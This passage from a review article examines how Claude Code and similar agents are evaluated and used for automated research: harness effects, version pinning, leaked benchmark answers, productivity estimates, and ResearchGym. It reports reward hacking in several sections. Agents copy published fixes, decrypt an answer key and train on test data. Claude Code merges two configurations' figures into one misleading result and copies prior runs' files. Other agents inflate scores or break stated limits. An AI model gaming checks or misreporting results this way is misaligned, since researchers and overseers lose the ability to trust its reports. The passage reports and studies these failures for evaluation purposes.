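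### Reconciling the results

The CORE-Bench jump was almost certainly real, and the power calculation does not undermine it. The calculation assumes that two runs disagree on about one task in seven, but Opus 4.5's outcomes must have differed on at least 16 of the 45 CORE-Bench tasks. Rerunning Liu and Han's hard tasks never changed the number solved by more than three. The remaining question is what caused the jump.

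A special fit between Opus 4.5 and Claude Code is not a sufficient explanation, because METR used the same model and found no advantage over a plain loop. The harness Claude Code was compared with is a better candidate. Liu and Han compared three mature coding agents, and METR's ReAct loop lets the model choose most of its own methods, whereas CORE-Agent gave lower-level instructions. If those instructions hampered Opus 4.5, Claude Code's 78% may be close to what any unobtrusive harness would have produced. The tasks could matter too, since getting someone else's research code to run is different work from fixing a bug. Running Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in mini-SWE-agent would help to separate these explanations.

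Liu and Han also found a few large effects and identified a likely mechanism for one of them. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set. When a reply reached the length limit for a single response, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, while OpenCode ended the run. Of the 34 runs that ended this way, 33 failed. Raising the limit recovered some of the tasks, but the improvement was not significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, however, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. A large harness effect on one model, such as the one on CORE-Bench, is therefore poor evidence of how the harness will affect another model.

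### Scores from a changing product

In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) refuse to evaluate models inside commercial harnesses. They argue that a score from Claude Code reflects Anthropic's engineering as well as the model, and that nobody can reproduce it "once the harness updates". For their 300-task benchmark, they wrote a harness that treats every model identically and published its code.

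Pinning the version, the usual reply to the second point, works only in part. Both inspect_swe and Liu and Han's setup can fix an exact release of Claude Code, and Inspect's *SWE-bench* page also pins the revision of the benchmark's data. But the model runs on a company's servers and can change or disappear. DeepSeek retired V4-Flash while Liu and Han were still working, and that name in its API now points to V4.1-Flash. Liu and Han's Claude Code runs also used releases ranging from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280.

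*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much an unpinned version matters. The study tested 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, an agent from Alibaba similar to Claude Code, with one fixed, self-hosted model. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice. The share of solved tasks did not improve significantly from the first release to the last, while token use nearly doubled. With only 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed a change of several points between two neighbouring releases, but a steady improvement over all 35 would have been easier to detect.

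Liu and Han ran a smaller test on Claude Code itself. With Opus 5, a release from September 2025 solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, and a release from a year later solved 35 or 36. The older release cost less than half as much, mainly because it did not turn on extended reasoning by default. Scores may therefore be more stable across versions than Ye and colleagues fear, though costs may be less stable than scores. Individual releases can still make results worse. In Qwen Code, changes to the model connection and history management were most often followed by worse results, and the caching bug in Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem belongs to the same category. Ben Sghaier and colleagues advise researchers to report the harness version along with the model.

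Pinning doesn't stop the score from mixing model and harness, and a neutral harness doesn't fully solve this either. HAL built CORE-Agent so that every model would face the same conditions, but it appears to have understated Opus 4.5's performance by a wide margin. An evaluator can run the model in both a simple harness and the vendor's own, rerun each, and keep web access, budget and prompts the same, as *ResearchGym* (2026) also requires for such comparisons.

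### Leaked answers

In Liu and Han's tests, web access mattered more than the choice of harness. Because SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, the correct fix is usually on GitHub. In early runs with an open network, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched it in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), while the Claude models did so in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that retrieved the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded the pass rates from all these runs and blocked network access, because an instruction in the prompt had not been enough.

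If agents found fixes more often for easier tasks, the 25-point gap overstates how much copying raised scores. Dan and colleagues measured the effect more directly by blocking access to GitHub. A frontier model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so about a third of the original results had depended on access to the answer.

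The low rate for Claude models in Liu and Han's runs does not carry over to other tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge successful runs on the original SWE-Bench Pro, with Claude models run in Claude Code. It found that Fable 5 deliberately exploited the benchmark far more often than the earlier Opus 4.7, while Fable 5.1 did so much less often than Fable 5. Anthropic reports that Claude models have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and that one worked out which benchmark it was taking so it could decrypt the answer key.

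Blocking the internet does not close the first of these routes, because the history can be inside the container. The public SWE-Bench Pro containers included later versions of each project, including the fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared them with cleaned copies and found that Opus 4.6's score dropped from 57.5% to 50.6%. This 7-point drop is larger than any difference Liu and Han found between harnesses with Opus 5.5.

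Dan and colleagues now delete that history, allow connections only to the model, and grade each solution in a fresh container. If they graded in the agent's own container, the agent could replace the Python program there with a script that prints "PASSED". They also disable web tools that run outside the container, where a network block has no effect. Liu and Han switched off Claude Code's WebSearch tool for their offline runs, and inspect_swe has a setting that does the same.

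## Claude Code as a tool for automated research

Unlike a coding benchmark task, a research question usually has no known answer that a script can test for, so the researcher has to decide in advance what will count as a good result. A researcher who hands a project to Claude Code typically supplies a question, a repository of code and data, a metric, a limit on time or spending, and a person or program to check the result.

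### Directed and unattended work

In directed work, the researcher reads each result, corrects mistakes and chooses the next step. In unattended work, Claude Code makes those choices, and auto mode or a fixed set of permissions replaces the researcher's approval. The instructions then have to cover everything from the start.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) shows how much setup automated research can involve. Its researchers gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, a folder with a published study's data and code. One file listed the scripts to run, the scripts to skip and the findings to reproduce. Another specified how many research questions to infer and left the study's title, authors and journal blank. The prompt fixed the procedure and output format, and a settings file blocked web search and access to the rest of the computer. Claude Code repaired incompatible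 software without being told to. Codex did so less reliably, and it averaged 47.2% accuracy over three runs with the prompt written for Claude Code. A prompt that suits one agent can therefore put another at a disadvantage.

If a script can compute the metric quickly, the researcher can leave the agent in a loop. The agent changes the code, measures the result and keeps the change only if the score improves. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised this method, known as autoresearch, with a training script of about 630 lines on which agents ran hundreds of experiments unattended. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) applied it to software that checks people's recitation of the Quran from memory. Claude Code and Codex each started from a stub that gave no answers and had to build a program that identifies the verses in an imperfect speech transcript.

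The agent in such a loop improves whatever the metric measures, so a flawed metric lets the agent raise the score without doing the intended work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### How much time directed work saves

To study directed work, METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it estimated how long the tasks would have taken without AI and divided that estimate by the time the person spent on them.

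METR measured the time spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several sessions were open. To estimate the time without AI, METR had GPT-4o summarise the agent's turns but keep the code changes, then had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful part of the output. METR told GPT-5 to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, setting up agents, or fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

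The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest ratio averaged at least 2.32 main agents working at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. METR suspects that working in parallel saves time, but seven people are too few to show that it caused the difference.

METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 by its staff. The model's were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and usually higher. GPT-5 also tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. When several staff members estimated their own speedup for a few days, every answer was below METR's figure. The measure of time spent is also rough, because a ten-minute window counts in full if the user sends one short message but not at all if they only read Claude's output.

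METR calls the ratio a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, for reasons that would apply even if the time estimates were perfect. People use Claude Code for work they would otherwise skip. In one staff member's sample of eight code submissions, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. People also spend part of the day on tasks that Claude Code doesn't speed up. In METR's example, a researcher who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is 2.5 times as productive over the whole day.

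### Tracing bugs to their source

Researchers who study software bugs need to know which commit, or saved set of changes, introduced each bug. The usual methods, called SZZ, take the lines that a fix changed and look up the commits that last touched them. This fails when the bug came from a change to other lines. If a developer renames a function but forgets to update a call to it, the fix changes the call, so SZZ finds the commit that last touched the call instead of the one that renamed the function.

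*Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude Code could find the commit that introduced a bug. The researchers gave it a repository, the details of the fix and a short prompt asking for that commit, with no advice on how to search. The test set contained 79 Java bugs for which developers had named the responsible commit when describing the fix. To hide the answers, the researchers edited those descriptions, removed all later commits and blocked network access. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5, attempted each bug three times.

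The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. Precision is the share of the commits the agent named that were correct, and recall is the share of the responsible commits that it found. Claude Code's precision was 0.767 and its recall 0.776, for an F1 of 0.771. The best of ten existing tools, Simple-SZZ-Agent, scored 0.696. An average Claude Code run cost $0.166 and took 50 seconds, compared with $0.266 and 81 seconds for Simple-SZZ-Agent.

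Simple-SZZ-Agent also runs on Claude Code and used the same model, so the difference between the two scores comes from how the researchers set up the task, not from the harness. Simple-SZZ-Agent gives the agent a prepared folder of candidate commits and tells it how to investigate them, whereas Kondo and colleagues let it search the whole repository. In 79.7% of runs, Claude Code first looked through the history and then opened individual commits. It rarely used `git blame`, the line-tracing command that SZZ methods rely on. Deleting all commit messages did not significantly change F1, which fell to 0.751, but raised the cost by about a fifth.

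Two of the researchers examined the 22 bugs on which at least one run disagreed with the recorded answer. Claude Code was wrong on six, the record was wrong on seven, and nine were ambiguous or incompletely recorded. In four of those nine, one commit had introduced a hidden fault and a later one had triggered it. The researchers corrected four of the wrong records, dropped 12 bugs that had no single clear answer, and rescored the saved results. Claude Code's F1 rose to 0.938 and Simple-SZZ-Agent's to 0.826.

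The first of these new scores is probably too high. The researchers rechecked only bugs on which Claude Code had disagreed with the record, so any wrong record it matched would have stayed in the data. All 12 dropped bugs had counted against it in at least one run. The original comparison, 0.771 against 0.696, does not have this bias.

### Inventing a method: ResearchGym

*ResearchGym*, published in February 2026, sets a much harder task, inventing a method that beats the existing ones. Its researchers chose five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They removed each paper's proposed method from its repository but left the data, the evaluation scripts and the baselines, which are the earlier methods the paper had improved on. The agent has to propose a new method, run the experiments and fill in a table of results. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, and each task has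 one primary sub-task.

A grading script, which the agent can also run, computes the paper's own metric. *ResearchGym* divides the agent's score on the primary sub-task by the published method's score, so 1.0 means the agent matched that method. Claude Code and Codex each had a limit of 24 hours and $20 of model use per task.

| Task | Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|
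| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| Processing materials-science text | No valid result | 0.490 |
| Matching images and text | No valid result | 0.966 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | No valid result | 0.171 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.217 | 0.497 |
| Average, with missing results as 0 | 0.240 | 0.621 |
| Average share of sub-tasks completed | 43.2% | 62.6% |

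Claude Code's average is low mostly because of the three missing results. But even the highest scores in the table are not advances. On the first task, the best baseline in the repository would score about 0.99, so neither agent improved on the baselines it started with.

The table compares two pairs that differ in both model and harness, so it cannot show whether Codex is the better harness or GPT-5.2-Codex the better model. METR's harness comparison found no significant advantage for either product. The scores could also change a good deal in a rerun. *ResearchGym*'s own agent, with GPT-5, averaged 31% accuracy over three runs of the first task but reached 80% in the best one. Opus 4.5 is also several releases old now, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

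The transcripts show what can go wrong when Claude Code runs unsupervised. In one run, it started a training job whose log stopped growing at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13, it checked the log at least six times and noticed that its timestamp had not changed. It decided that the job was probably still running and that the output was buffered, but the job had crashed. In another run, it found duplicate Python processes and tried to clean up by killing every Python process on the machine, which also ended its own run.

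### Reward hacking

The missing result for matching images and text was a case of what *ResearchGym* calls subtle reward hacking. Claude Code had tested two configurations. One found the right text for an image 79.0% of the time but the right image for a text only 0.1% of the time, and the other scored 0.1% and 79.26%. Claude Code reported the two high figures together, as if one configuration had achieved both. The researchers rejected the result when they checked it. Claude Code had also swapped the labels of two other tests in the same submission, so carelessness may be part of the explanation.

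In an earlier, plainer case, Claude Code could not generate the data it needed for the time-series task, so it searched the disk and copied files from previous agents' runs. This happened while the researchers were setting up the benchmark, and they isolated the workspaces before the final runs. *ResearchGym* also uses a second agent to inspect the logs and file changes after each run. The researchers tested this second agent by planting known kinds of cheating, so the test does not show how well it would catch new kinds.

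*PostTrainBench* (2026) found agents breaking rules more openly. Their task was to improve a small language model's benchmark score by training it further. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), the agents in *PostTrainBench* included Claude Code and Codex. Some agents trained on the test data, and some submitted a ready-made model in place of their own. Others broke explicit limits on using outside models after those limits had dropped out of the context window. In Claude Code, a researcher can guard against the last problem by putting the rules in CLAUDE.md, which survives compaction.

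Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score in *PostTrainBench*, 23.2%, and also the most flags for contamination, 12 in 84 runs. The count is approximate because a language model raised the flags, and *PostTrainBench* warns that it may have flagged some clean runs and missed some contaminated ones. Even so, when an unattended agent gets a high score, someone needs to check how it got it.

Reviewing the finished paper is a weaker check. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, each write 39 papers at about $9 per paper, and rated them on a review scale called SAR, on which 6 is the acceptance threshold for ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, and eight (21%) reached 6. Codex's averaged 4.93. Papers from FARS, a purpose-built research system that cost about $1,040 per paper, averaged 5.06. These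 ratings suggest that Claude Code can produce a plausible paper cheaply, but a reviewer who sees only the paper may not be able to tell whether its numbers are sound. In the image-matching case, 79.0% and 79.26% would have looked like a good result to anyone who had not checked which configuration produced each figure.

### Automated alignment research

Several groups have used Claude models to automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Their results are evidence about the models more than about Claude Code:

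- Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran Opus 4.8 agents in a harness of their own and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed.
- Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, do not name the harness for their Opus 4.6 agents, which found ways to inflate their scores that none of the researchers had predicted.
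- Arcadia Impact, in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, used its own harness, ARCH, and saw agents resubmit the same work to profit from random variation in the scoring.

In all three projects, the researchers could at least score the agents' work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers alignment questions that have no such score and that people find hard to judge. It argues that agents could make systematic errors on these questions that neither they nor human researchers notice, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Developers might then trust an unsafe model. Kondo and colleagues could settle many of their disputed cases by reading the commits and running the code, but there is no comparable test for whether a safety argument is sound.
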